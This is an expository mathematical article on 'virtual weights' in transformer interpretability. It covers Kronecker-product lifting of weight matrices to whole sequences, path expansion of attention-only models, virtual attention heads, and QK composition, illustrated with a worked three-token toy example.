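# Virtual weights in transformers: extending embedding-space matrices to a whole sequence

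## What a transformer computes and what "virtual weights" means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. At every position in a text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large collection of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for any input text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, would like to read the weights roughly as a programmer reads code. Individual weight matrices are close to unreadable, so researchers multiply several together and call some of the products virtual weights. The model doesn't store these products, but anyone who has its weights can compute them.

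### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a column with a 1 in that token's row and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has d rows and one column for each vocabulary entry, so multiplying it by a one-hot vector picks out the column for that token. A text of n tokens becomes n vectors of length d, which form the columns of a d × n matrix X. The length d may be a few hundred in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones.

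From there on, each component computes an update from the current vectors and adds it back to them (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that introduced virtual weights, compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum for every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

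Between the embedding and the output, a standard transformer alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. For every position, a head computes how much to take from that position and from each earlier one. These proportions make up its attention pattern, A. To compute them, the head multiplies the stream by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to get vectors called queries and keys, and then compares each query with the keys. A third matrix, W_V, extracts the content that the head will move, and a fourth, W_O, turns that content back into a vector of length d. The head's internal vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.

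The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Its matrix W_in maps the stream vector to a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function applied to each entry gives the activations of the layer's neurons, and W_out maps those back to length d. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts each stream vector into one score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

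In the field's vocabulary, a component reads from the stream through its input matrices and writes to it through its output matrix.

| Component | Reads from the stream through | Writes to the stream through |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | nothing (its input is the one-hot tokens) | W_E |
| Attention head | W_Q, W_K and W_V | W_O |
| MLP layer | W_in | W_out |
| Unembedding | W_U | nothing (its output is the logits) |

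Every matrix in the table is a parameter, fixed once training ends. The stream vectors, queries, keys, neuron values and attention pattern are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. Strictly, a finding about activations holds only for the texts on which they were measured, whereas a matrix built from parameters alone is the same for all texts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) find weights attractive because a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear. But they warn that two units that never interact on real text may still have a large weight between them.

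### Why single matrices are hard to read

The entry in row 17 and column 300 of W_out gives the amount by which neuron 300 moves the stream along the 17th coordinate. But the 17th coordinate need not stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another. For any rotation matrix R, we can replace every writing matrix W by RW and every reading matrix W by WRᵀ. This rotates all the stream vectors by R, but each reading matrix rotates them back because RᵀR is the identity, so the model gives the same outputs as before with different weights.

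Ferrando and colleagues explain that neuron values, unlike stream coordinates, can't be rotated freely, because a nonlinear function acts on each value separately and rotating them first would change the result. An individual neuron is therefore more natural to interpret than an individual stream coordinate, although in practice many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Tokens also have fixed axes, since each coordinate corresponds to a vocabulary entry. So researchers keep multiplying matrices until both the rows and the columns of the product correspond to things with their own meaning, such as tokens or neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe this as contextualizing the parameters.

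A toy model with three tokens, d = 2 and no layers between embedding and unembedding is enough to show the gain. Let the embedding send "New" to (1, 0), "York" to (0, 1) and "City" to (−1, −1). Let the rows of the unembedding be (−1, −1) for "New", (2, 0) for "York" and (0, 2) for "City". Nobody could guess from any one of these six pairs what the model does. The entries of the product W_U W_E are the dot products of the two lists:

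| Logit for the next token | after "New" | after "York" | after "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| "York" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "City" | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The highest logit in each column is for "York" after "New", "City" after "York", and "New" after "City". If we rotate the plane by a quarter turn, the three embeddings become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), and the unembedding rows become (1, −1), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The rotation changes all six vectors but leaves all nine products in the table the same.

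The equations of every transformer contain the product W_U W_E, which describes the direct path from a token through the residual stream to the output. Elhage and colleagues write that in trained models this product often seems to represent word pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### The product that links two components

Multiplying weights for this purpose began with image models. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and called the product of adjacent layers' weight matrices "expanded weights". The researchers ignored the nonlinear functions between those layers or replaced each with the closest linear operation, so an expanded weight is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. For example, one neuron detects boundaries by responding to a change between coarse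 and fine texture in either direction. Certain neurons two layers earlier excite it for one direction and inhibit it for the other. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, which then show no connection where there is a strong one.

Ten months later, Elhage and colleagues, a group that again included Chris Olah, extended the idea to transformers. Part of the difficulty disappears there because the residual stream carries each component's output unchanged to every later layer. They could therefore define virtual weights between any two layers as "the product of the output weights of one layer with the input weights" of another. In symbols, this is W_I W_O, with the later layer's matrix on the left.

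To derive the formula, suppose the earlier component has internal activations a and adds W_O a to the stream. When the later component reads, the stream holds W_O a + r, where r is the sum of everything other components have added. Multiplying by W_I gives W_I W_O a + W_I r. The first term is the earlier component's whole direct contribution to the later one's input, and it depends on the text only through a. Entry (i, j) of W_I W_O is the amount added to the input of the later component's unit i when the earlier component's unit j has activation 1. The product is zero if the later component reads from none of the directions that the earlier one writes to.

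This remains the standard sense of the term. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are components, and associates each edge with a product of this kind. An attention head reads in three ways, so an earlier component has three virtual weights into it: W_Q W_O, W_K W_O and W_V W_O, where W_O belongs to the earlier component. These differ from the head's own OV matrix, W_O W_V, and QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, whose factors both come from the same head. Turner and colleagues use virtual weights between individual interpretable units rather than whole components. These units are tokens, positions, logits and the features of a transcoder, a sparse substitute for an MLP layer whose features are easier to understand than neurons.

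The product W_I W_O describes only the path through the residual stream from one component's write to another's read. It leaves out what happens inside a component, such as the MLP's nonlinear function or the softmax that produces an attention pattern. Tan and colleagues also point out that most transformers apply layer normalization before each read. This rescales each stream vector by an amount that depends on the vector, so W_I W_O describes the interaction only up to a factor that varies with the input. The models in their experiments have no normalization layers, so the product is exact for them.

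Virtual weights are also more numerous than the parameters behind them. With d = 768 and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, the virtual weights from one MLP layer to another form a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries, while the two matrices that produce it have about 4.7 million in total. The product's rank cannot exceed 768, so the model cannot set its entries independently. This bottleneck is severe in deep models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they have to communicate with a similar number of neurons in later layers. This is a major reason their paper breaks communication between layers into pairwise products instead of trying to interpret the stream directly.

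### The same matrix at every position

The product W_I W_O acts on the vector at one position, but a text of n tokens has n such vectors. Menon (2025), in *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures*, uses "virtual weights" for an operator on the whole sequence, describing them as the "effective linear transformation imposed by a circuit, independent of the specific input sequence". A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some part of the computation. Formally, the virtual weight of a d × d matrix W that acts on embedding vectors is I_n ⊗ W, where I_n is the n × n identity matrix and ⊗ is the Kronecker product. This nd × nd matrix has n copies of W down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it applies W to each position's vector independently of the others.

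Menon wrote the paper in autumn 2025 as coursework for Budapest Semesters in Mathematics. The course, ELTE's *Directed Reading Program*, teaches mathematical writing, and each student writes a short paper with a doctoral student as mentor. Menon aims to explain the framework of Elhage and colleagues and reports no experiments. The paper is useful because Menon writes out definitions and proofs that the original leaves informal, but the definition of a virtual weight Menon uses is not what most researchers mean by the term.

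The two definitions are still compatible, because W_I W_O is the matrix we compute and I_n ⊗ (W_I W_O) applies it at every position. For the text "New York City" in the toy model above, we compute the 3 × 3 table W_U W_E once. The operator I_3 ⊗ W_U W_E is a 9 × 9 matrix with three copies of that table on its diagonal, and applying it to the three one-hot vectors returns the table's three columns, one at each position. A longer text only requires more copies of the same table. Elhage and colleagues had already written Id ⊗ W_U W_E for this direct path, and Menon adds a formal definition of the lifted matrix as an object in its own right.

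The two definitions cover different matrices. Menon's formula applies to any d × d weight matrix, even one that hasn't been multiplied by anything, whereas a virtual weight in the older sense always joins two components. Read literally, the formula also excludes W_U W_E, whose dimensions both equal the vocabulary size, although Menon later applies the construction to that product. "Lifted weight" is a less ambiguous name for I_n ⊗ W, based on Menon's description of lifting small matrices into the full sequence space, and it leaves "virtual weight" free for the product. Confusingly, Elhage and colleagues also use "virtual weights" in an appendix for expressions containing the attention pattern A, which change with the prompt.

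## Extending an embedding matrix to every position in a sequence

The lifted weight I_n ⊗ W uses the Kronecker product, which combines two matrices of any size. To form P ⊗ Q, we replace each entry P_ij of P with the block P_ij Q. If P is m × n and Q is p × q, the result is mp × nq. Higham (2020) notes in *What is the Kronecker Product?* that, unlike an ordinary matrix product, P ⊗ Q contains every product of an entry of P with an entry of Q. Kronecker products suit processes that split into two separate parts, such as Higham's example of image blur that separates into horizontal and vertical blur. In a transformer, the two parts are a token's position and the content of its vector.

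The order of the factors matters. For three positions and a 2 × 2 matrix W, the two possible orders give

```
           [ W  0  0 ]                [ W11·I_3   W12·I_3 ]
I_3 ⊗ W =  [ 0  W  0 ]     W ⊗ I_3 =  [ W21·I_3   W22·I_3 ]
           [ 0  0  W ]
```

The matrix on the left is the lifted weight. In the matrix on the right, each entry of W is replaced by that entry times the 3 × 3 identity. Both are 6 × 6 matrices with the same entries in different places.

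### Flattening the sequence into one vector

I_n ⊗ W has nd columns, so it multiplies vectors of length nd, but the model represents a text as a d × n matrix X. The vec operator turns X into such a vector by stacking its columns in token order. Multiplying vec(X) by I_n ⊗ W applies one copy of W to each token's vector, so the result is the stack of Wx_1, Wx_2, …, Wx_n, which is vec(WX).

A more general identity covers multiplication on both sides of X:

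vec(MXN) = (Nᵀ ⊗ M) vec(X)

Kschischang (2022), in *Kronecker Product and Vectorization*, proves that vec(MXN) = (Nᵀ ⊗ M) vec(X) by working one column at a time. Here vec stacks a matrix's columns into one vector. Column j of XN is Σ_k N_kj x_k, where x_k is column k of X, so column j of MXN is Σ_k N_kj M x_k. Block k of vec(X) is x_k, so the matrix that maps vec(X) to vec(MXN) has N_kj M as its (j, k) block. Since N_kj is the (j, k) entry of Nᵀ, that matrix is Nᵀ ⊗ M.

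Setting M = W and N = I_n gives the lifted weight. Setting M = I_d gives Nᵀ ⊗ I_d, which mixes positions without mixing the coordinates within each vector. Menon defines the action of a Kronecker product on a matrix without vec, as (P ⊗ Q)X = QXPᵀ. This is the same identity with M = Q and N = Pᵀ. The left factor P acts on positions, and the right factor Q acts on each position's vector.

### An example with three tokens

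Let d = 2 and n = 3, and let W be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). It swaps a vector's two coordinates and doubles what was the first one. Suppose the three tokens have the vectors x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and x_3 = (1, 1). Then vec(X) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the whole computation is

```
[ 0 1 0 0 0 0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 0 ]
[ 2 0 0 0 0 0 ] [ 0 ]   [ 2 ]
[ 0 0 0 1 0 0 ] [ 0 ] = [ 1 ]
[ 0 0 2 0 0 0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 0 ]
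[ 0 0 0 0 0 1 ] [ 1 ]   [ 1 ]
[ 0 0 0 0 2 0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 2 ]
```

Splitting the answer into pairs gives (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2), which are Wx_1, Wx_2 and Wx_3. Changing x_2 would change only the middle pair.

### Why papers disagree about the order of the factors

Some papers write W ⊗ I and others write I ⊗ W. Both can be right, because the order of the factors depends on how each paper arranges the tokens in an array and then flattens it.

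Many machine learning papers store tokens as the rows of an n × d array and multiply by weights on the right. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*. They stack the rows into one long vector, so a matrix M acting on every token becomes I_n ⊗ Mᵀ. The transpose appears only because tokens are rows instead of columns, and a row vector times M has the same entries as Mᵀ times the corresponding column vector. With W = Mᵀ, their operator is identical to Menon's. The long vector is also identical, since it lists the tokens in order.

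*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same n × d array but stacks its columns, so the long vector lists every token's first coordinate, then every token's second, and so on. The same per-token matrix then becomes Mᵀ ⊗ I_n.

| Source | Array and operation | How it is flattened | Operator on the long vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon | d × n, WX | token by token | I_n ⊗ W |
| Lin and colleagues | n × d, XM | token by token | I_n ⊗ Mᵀ |
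| Atad and colleagues | n × d, XM | coordinate by coordinate | Mᵀ ⊗ I_n |

A permutation matrix called the commutation matrix converts one ordering of the long vector into the other. Kschischang and Higham show that it also converts A ⊗ B into B ⊗ A by rearranging rows and columns. So for a square W, I_n ⊗ W and W ⊗ I_n have the same rank, eigenvalues and norms.

Mixing the conventions still gives wrong answers, and software raises no error because the sizes match. NumPy, the standard Python array library, flattens arrays row by row by default. If we store the three-token example as a 2 × 3 array, this flattening gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying by I_3 ⊗ W gives (0, 2, 0, 2, 1, 2), and reshaping this to 2 × 3 gives the columns (0, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 2), of which only the first is correct. The correct operator for row-by-row ordering is W ⊗ I_3, which returns (0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 2), the two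 rows of WX.

Elhage and colleagues aren't fully consistent about the layout of the residual stream either. Their table of variables gives its shape as n × d, but their formula for the attention pattern, softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), works as an ordinary matrix product only if x is d × n. Their tensor notation is less sensitive to the layout, because the left factor acts on positions and the right factor acts on vectors however the array is stored.

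### Rectangular matrices and biases

The derivation doesn't require W to be square. In *From Embeddings to Dyson Series*, Chang (2026) writes the embedding of one token as x_i = W_E e_i, where W_E is the embedding matrix and e_i is the token's one-hot vector. To embed a whole text of n tokens, we stack their one-hot vectors and multiply by I_n ⊗ W_E, which has nd rows and nV columns for a vocabulary of size V. Menon extends W_V, W_O and W_U in the same way in proofs. Two extended matrices can be multiplied whenever the original matrices can.

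An MLP layer is also what Chang calls a purely local operator, but because it includes a nonlinear function, the whole layer cannot be written as a single lifted matrix W. Its weight matrices W_in and W_out can each be lifted. Atad and colleagues write the layer as two lifted matrices with a diagonal matrix between them whose entries depend on the input.

Biases cause a smaller problem. Many layers compute Wx + b, where b is a fixed vector that the model learned in training. Over a whole sequence this becomes

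(I_n ⊗ W) vec(X) + 1_n ⊗ b

where 1_n is a column of n ones, so that 1_n ⊗ b is n copies of b in a stack. The map is now affine instead of linear. It sends the zero vector to a nonzero one, and no matrix alone can do that. When two such maps follow each other, the first bias passes through the second matrix, and the total bias is W_2 b_1 + b_2.

Menon avoids this extra term by adding a coordinate that always equals 1, as do Elhage and colleagues. The vector x becomes (x, 1), and W becomes a matrix W′ with b as an extra column and (0, …, 0, 1) as an extra row. In the example, a bias of (3, 0) gives W′ the rows (0, 1, 3), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). W′ sends (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which is Wx_1 + b followed by the 1. The map is linear again, though each position now has one more dimension, and I_n ⊗ W′ describes the whole sequence. Elhage and colleagues add that in attention-only models, the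 biases mostly multiply out to a bias on the logits.

### The mixed-product rule

Most of the useful properties of lifted weights follow from one rule for multiplying Kronecker products:

(P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS

Menon proves the rule (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS by block multiplication. Block (i, k) of the left side is Σ_j (P_ij Q)(R_jk S). Since P_ij and R_jk are numbers, this equals (Σ_j P_ij R_jk) QS. The sum in brackets is the (i, k) entry of PR, so this is block (i, k) of PR ⊗ QS. The rule also follows from how these matrices act on X. The matrix R ⊗ S turns X into SXRᵀ, and P ⊗ Q then turns that into QSXRᵀPᵀ. This equals (QS)X(PR)ᵀ, which is the result of applying PR ⊗ QS to X.

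With identity matrices on the left, the rule becomes (I_n ⊗ U)(I_n ⊗ W) = I_n ⊗ UW, so lifted weights multiply as the small matrices do. They also add in the same way, and if W has an inverse, then I_n ⊗ W⁻¹ is the inverse of I_n ⊗ W. In the three-token example, W² is twice the identity, so we know without squaring the 6 × 6 matrix I_3 ⊗ W that applying it twice doubles every vector in the sequence.

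The other standard properties are just as easy to read from W.

| Property | For W | For I_n ⊗ W | In the example (n = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | r | nr | 2 becomes 6 |
| Eigenvalues | λ_1, …, λ_d | the same values, n times each | √2 and −√2, three times each |
| Determinant | δ | δⁿ | −2 becomes −8 |
| Frobenius norm | f | √n f | √5 becomes √15 |
| Largest singular value | s | s | 2 stays 2 |

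The eigenvalues follow from the mixed-product rule. If Wy = λy and u is any vector with n entries, then (I_n ⊗ W)(u ⊗ y) = u ⊗ Wy = λ(u ⊗ y). There are n independent choices of u, so each eigenvalue of W appears n times as often in I_n ⊗ W. The rank is also multiplied by n, because rank(P ⊗ Q) is the product of the two ranks. If a head's OV matrix is 768 × 768 with rank 64, lifting it to 2,048 positions produces an operator on 1,572,864 dimensions with rank 131,072. The rank is one twelfth of the dimension in both cases, so the lifted matrix is as much of a bottleneck as the original.

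The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, grows by a factor of √n when W is lifted to I_n ⊗ W, because the lifted matrix contains n copies of every entry of W. A longer text therefore gives a larger norm even though the weights are the same. Ratios of norms can also change. For example, one measure of how strongly two matrices connect is ‖UW‖ divided by ‖U‖‖W‖. Lifting both matrices multiplies the numerator by √n and the denominator by n, so the ratio falls by a factor of √n. Such measurements should be made on U and W before lifting.

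### Commuting with everything that mixes positions

The operator A ⊗ I_d only mixes positions, according to an n × n matrix A. By the mixed-product rule, multiplying it by I_n ⊗ W in either order gives A ⊗ W. In ordinary matrix notation, this means W(XAᵀ) = (WX)Aᵀ. An attention head's action on a sequence also has the form A ⊗ W.

Suppose that A replaces the third token's vector with the average of the first two. In the example this average is (½, ½), and W sends it to (½, 1). If we apply W first, the first two vectors become (0, 2) and (1, 0), and their average is again (½, 1). If the layer also adds a bias b, mixing before the layer adds b once, while mixing after it adds b times the sum of the mixing weights. The results are the same if those weights sum to 1, which softmax guarantees for an attention pattern.

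Conversely, lifted weights are the only operators on the long vector that commute with A ⊗ I_d for every A. To prove this, let T be an nd × nd matrix that commutes with every such matrix, and divide it into d × d blocks T_ij. Take A to be E_kl, the matrix with a 1 in row k and column l and 0 elsewhere.

- Multiplying T on the left by E_kl ⊗ I_d moves block row l of T into block row k and erases everything else.
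- Multiplying T on the right by the same matrix moves block column k into block column l and erases everything else.

These two products must be equal, but the first can be nonzero only in block row k and the second only in block column l. Both are therefore zero outside block (k, l), so T_lj = 0 whenever j ≠ l. Inside block (k, l), the first product has T_ll and the second has T_kk, so T_ll = T_kk. Since this holds for all k and l, T is block diagonal with the same block W in every diagonal position, which means T = I_n ⊗ W.

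*Matrix Center* (McCuan, 2020) gives this argument for 1 × 1 blocks, where it shows that only multiples of the identity commute with every n × n matrix. The result for lifted weights is a special case of a general theorem about what commutes with a tensor product, given in the lecture notes *Commutation*, which follow Bourbaki's *Algebra*.

The theorem gives a second definition of a lifted weight that doesn't mention blocks. A linear operation on a sequence is a lifted weight exactly when, for every matrix A, mixing positions with A before the operation gives the same result as mixing them after it. Checking only the attention patterns a language model can produce isn't enough. In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, and an operation that copies the first token's vector to every position commutes with every attention pattern. Mixing before the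 copy leaves the first vector unchanged, and mixing after it averages identical vectors. But copying moves information between positions, so it isn't a lifted weight. Ruling it out requires a matrix A that the model's softmax can't generate, such as one that swaps the first two positions.

### What lifting adds and what it would cost

I_n ⊗ W contains no information about the model beyond W itself. Given n, we can build it from W, and W is its top left block. Lifting W in this way is useful because a transformer's weights multiply the "vector" side of X while attention patterns multiply the "position" side, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to combine these steps into a single expression. Once both kinds of operation act on the same long vector, we can combine any sequence of them using ordinary matrix algebra.

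Storing the full matrix would take an impractical amount of memory. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, so d = 768, and they processed up to 2,048 tokens at a time. A d × d weight matrix W in such a model has 589,824 entries. I_n ⊗ W has 1,572,864 rows and as many columns, or about 2.5 trillion entries. At four bytes per entry, W takes 2.4 megabytes and I_n ⊗ W takes 9.9 terabytes. Only one in every 2,048 of those entries belongs to a copy of W, and the rest are zeros.

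In practice, programs compute WX without forming the Kronecker product. This takes about 1.2 billion multiplications for a full-length text, compared with 2.5 trillion for naive multiplication by the large matrix. Higham describes such savings as the practical point of Kronecker structure, and warns that MATLAB's kron function can generate very large matrices. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping even the small products in factored form. Their token-to-token matrices can be 50,000 × 50,000 but have rank at most 64. Since AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, a 64 × 64 matrix is enough to find them.

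The savings disappear when an operator on the sequence doesn't factor. Atad and colleagues combine attention, MLP layers and normalization into one operator for a particular input, and no single small W generates it. The operator has n²d² entries, or about 9.7 billion for a 128-token text in a model with d = 768. Even with a method that reduces memory use, they limited their experiments to models of up to a billion parameters and inputs of moderate length.

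## Combining extended matrices into the effective transformation of a circuit

Each of an attention head's three steps acts on only one side of the sequence matrix X. I_n ⊗ W_V extracts a value vector at every position, A ⊗ I averages these values across positions according to the attention pattern A, and I_n ⊗ W_O turns each average back into a stream vector. By the mixed-product rule, the three steps collapse into one:

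(I_n ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ I)(I_n ⊗ W_V) = A ⊗ W_O W_V

Elhage and colleagues introduced this form of the attention head, and Menon proves that it equals W_O W_V X Aᵀ in ordinary matrix notation. Block (i, j) of the operator is A_ij W_OV, where W_OV = W_O W_V is the head's OV matrix. So position i always receives W_OV x_j from position j, scaled by the single number A_ij.

To continue the three-token example, let W, with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), be the OV matrix of a head. Suppose that on this text the first position attends to itself, the second divides its attention equally between the first two tokens, and the third attends only to the second. Then A has rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the head computes

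```
[ 0  1  0  0  0  0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 0 ]
[ 2  0  0  0  0  0 ] [ 0 ]   [ 2 ]
[ 0  ½  0  ½  0  0 ] [ 0 ] = [ ½ ]
[ 1  0  1  0  0  0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 1 ]
[ 0  0  0  1  0  0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 1 ]
[ 0  0  2  0  0  0 ] [ 1 ]   [ 0 ]
```

The three outputs are (0, 2), (½, 1) and (1, 0). The last two columns of the matrix are zero because no position attends to the third token.

Menon calls I_n ⊗ W_O W_V the head's "effective OV weight". In the example, it returns (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2), which is what the head would write if every position attended only to itself. It determines what the head would copy from a token at any position, but not which tokens the head copies from or in what proportions. A head that always attends to the previous token can therefore have the same effective OV weight as one that always attends to the first token. To get the head's actual operator, we multiply the effective OV weight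 by A ⊗ I, on either side because the two commute.

### Multiplying out a one-layer model

A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the outputs of its heads to the stream and unembeds the result. As operators on the one-hot tokens, these steps are

(I ⊗ W_U) (I ⊗ I + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (I ⊗ W_E)

The term I ⊗ I stands for the residual stream. Multiplying out the brackets gives

I ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E

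This is the path expansion of the model. It has one term for the direct path from a token to the logits, which skips the attention layer, and one term for the path through each head. Elhage and colleagues regard it as their key trick because it turns a product of layers into a sum of terms that we can study one at a time. Every matrix to the right of a ⊗ sign is a token-to-token table like W_U W_E.

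We can check the expansion on the toy model for "New York City" from the first section by adding a head whose OV matrix is W. The product W_U W W_E gives the head's effect on the logits when it attends fully to one token:

| Effect on the logit for | attending to "New" | attending to "York" | attending to "City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| "York" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "City" | 4 | 0 | −4 |

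With the pattern A above, the "York" position attends half to "New" and half to itself, so the head adds the average of the first two columns to the logits there. The direct path adds the "York" column of W_U W_E.

| Logit at the position of "York" | Direct path | Path through the head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | −1 | −1½ | −2½ |
| "York" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "City" | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Running the model step by step gives the same totals. The stream vector for "York" is (0, 1). The head adds (½, 1), which is W applied to the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Unembedding the sum, (½, 2), gives −2½, 1 and 4.

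The expansion is exact for a model without layer normalization. But it isn't a linear function of the tokens, because the model computes each A^h from them. If we record each A^h on one text and hold it constant, the expression becomes a single fixed matrix.

### Two layers and virtual attention heads

A second attention layer adds another bracket to the product:

(I ⊗ W_U) (I ⊗ I + Σ A² ⊗ W²) (I ⊗ I + Σ A¹ ⊗ W¹) (I ⊗ W_E)

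Here A¹ and W¹ are the attention pattern and OV matrix of a first-layer head, A² and W² belong to a second-layer head, and each sum runs over the heads in its layer. The superscripts label layers and aren't powers. Multiplying out gives the direct path and a term for each head, as before, along with a term for every pair of heads:

(A²A¹) ⊗ (W_U W² W¹ W_E)

This term describes information that the first head moves from one position to another and the second head then moves again. It has the same form as the term for a single head, with A²A¹ as the attention pattern and W²W¹ as the OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. The name fits because A²A¹ meets the usual requirements of an attention pattern. It has no negative entries, its rows sum to 1, and it gives no weight to later positions if neither head does.

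Suppose the second layer of the three-token example has a head with the same attention pattern A and OV matrix W as the head in the first layer. The product A² has rows (1, 0, 0), (¾, ¼, 0) and (½, ½, 0). Its third row gives the first token a weight of ½, even though the third position doesn't attend to that token in either layer, because information from the first token reaches the third position through the second. Since applying W twice doubles a vector, the virtual head writes x_1 + x_2 = (1, 1) at the third position.

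Two heads that each attend to the previous token likewise form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no single head that attended two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful about attending that far back. They also imagine a virtual head that finds the subject of the previous clause by combining a head that finds the previous clause with one that finds a subject. Both ideas are conjectures, and virtual heads contributed little in the small two-layer model they studied.

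The same expansion works at any depth. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas derived it for a different purpose in *Attention is not all you need*, earlier in 2021, and Elhage and colleagues name that paper as the most striking precedent for their own. Dong and colleagues proved that the output of an attention-only network is a sum over paths, plus a bias. Each path multiplies the tokens by an input-dependent matrix on one side and a fixed product of weights on the other.

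With L layers of H heads, there are C(L, k) Hᵏ paths through exactly k heads, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the L layers. Summing over k gives (1 + H)ᴸ paths in total. For two layers of 12 heads, that makes 169 paths, of which 144 are virtual heads. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Even if we ignore its MLP layers, it has 9,504 paths through two heads, 380,160 through three and about 23 trillion altogether. Nobody can inspect all of these, so the expansion is useful for a deep model only if a small number of paths account for most of the model's output.

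Dong and colleagues found one reason to expect short paths to matter more. Without skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, the only remaining paths go through a head in every layer. They prove that if the weights in such a network are small enough, the vectors at all positions converge towards a single shared vector, at a doubly exponential rate in the number of layers. Skip connections restore the short paths, and they conclude that a deep attention network with skip connections behaves like an ensemble of shallow ones.

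### What drives an MLP neuron

Path expansion can end at an MLP neuron instead of at the logits. A neuron's input, before the nonlinear function, is a linear function of the stream, so we only have to replace W_U with the MLP's input matrix W_in. In a one-layer model with attention followed by an MLP layer, the inputs to all the neurons are

I ⊗ W_in W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_in W_OV^h W_E

applied to the one-hot tokens, ignoring biases and normalization. Entry (k, t) of W_in W_E is the amount by which token t excites or inhibits neuron k at its own position. The same entry of W_in W_OV^h W_E is the amount that t contributes from elsewhere when head h attends to it fully. With 12 heads, each pair of a neuron and a token therefore has 13 fixed numbers.

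The multiplication can't continue through the nonlinear function, because the function's effect on a sum isn't the sum of its effects on the terms. Elhage and colleagues treat the neurons' activations as a new set of inputs and start multiplying again from there. If this is the last layer, W_U W_out gives each neuron's effect on every logit. Between two MLP layers, the products are W_in W_out for the direct path and W_in W_OV^h W_out for the path through an intervening head.

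### Why attention scores need a third factor

The products so far describe what heads move. The scores that determine where heads attend have a different form because each depends on two stream vectors. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score between destination i and source j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. For the whole sequence, the scores form the n × n matrix Xᵀ W_QK X. Since X appears twice, doubling every stream vector quadruples the scores, so multiplying vec(X) by a fixed matrix cannot produce them. The map is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query side when the key side is held constant, and vice versa.

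In the first layer, this causes little trouble. Each stream vector is the embedding of one token, so the scores come from the fixed matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, which has one entry for every pair of tokens. (This leaves out position, which models handle in several different ways.) In the second layer, the stream also contains the outputs of the first-layer heads, and both the query and the key may draw on them. If X is the sequence of embeddings, substituting X + Σ W¹XA¹ᵀ on both sides and multiplying out gives terms of the form

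A_q Xᵀ M X A_kᵀ

Elhage and colleagues write such a term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ M. The first factor says how an earlier head moved information into the query, the second says how an earlier head moved information into the key, and the matrix M says how the two then combine into a score. When one side comes straight from the embeddings, its factor is the identity. The expression has six indices: two for the positions being compared, two for the positions where the information started, and two for coordinates of the embeddings. (Elhage and colleagues place the transposes differently.)

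| What the second-layer head compares | Term | Fixed matrix M |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings on both sides | I ⊗ I ⊗ M | W_QK |
| Earlier head's output in the query | A¹ ⊗ I ⊗ M | W¹ᵀ W_QK |
| Earlier head's output in the key | I ⊗ A¹ ⊗ M | W_QK W¹ |
| Earlier heads' outputs in both | A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ M | W_qᵀ W_QK W_k |

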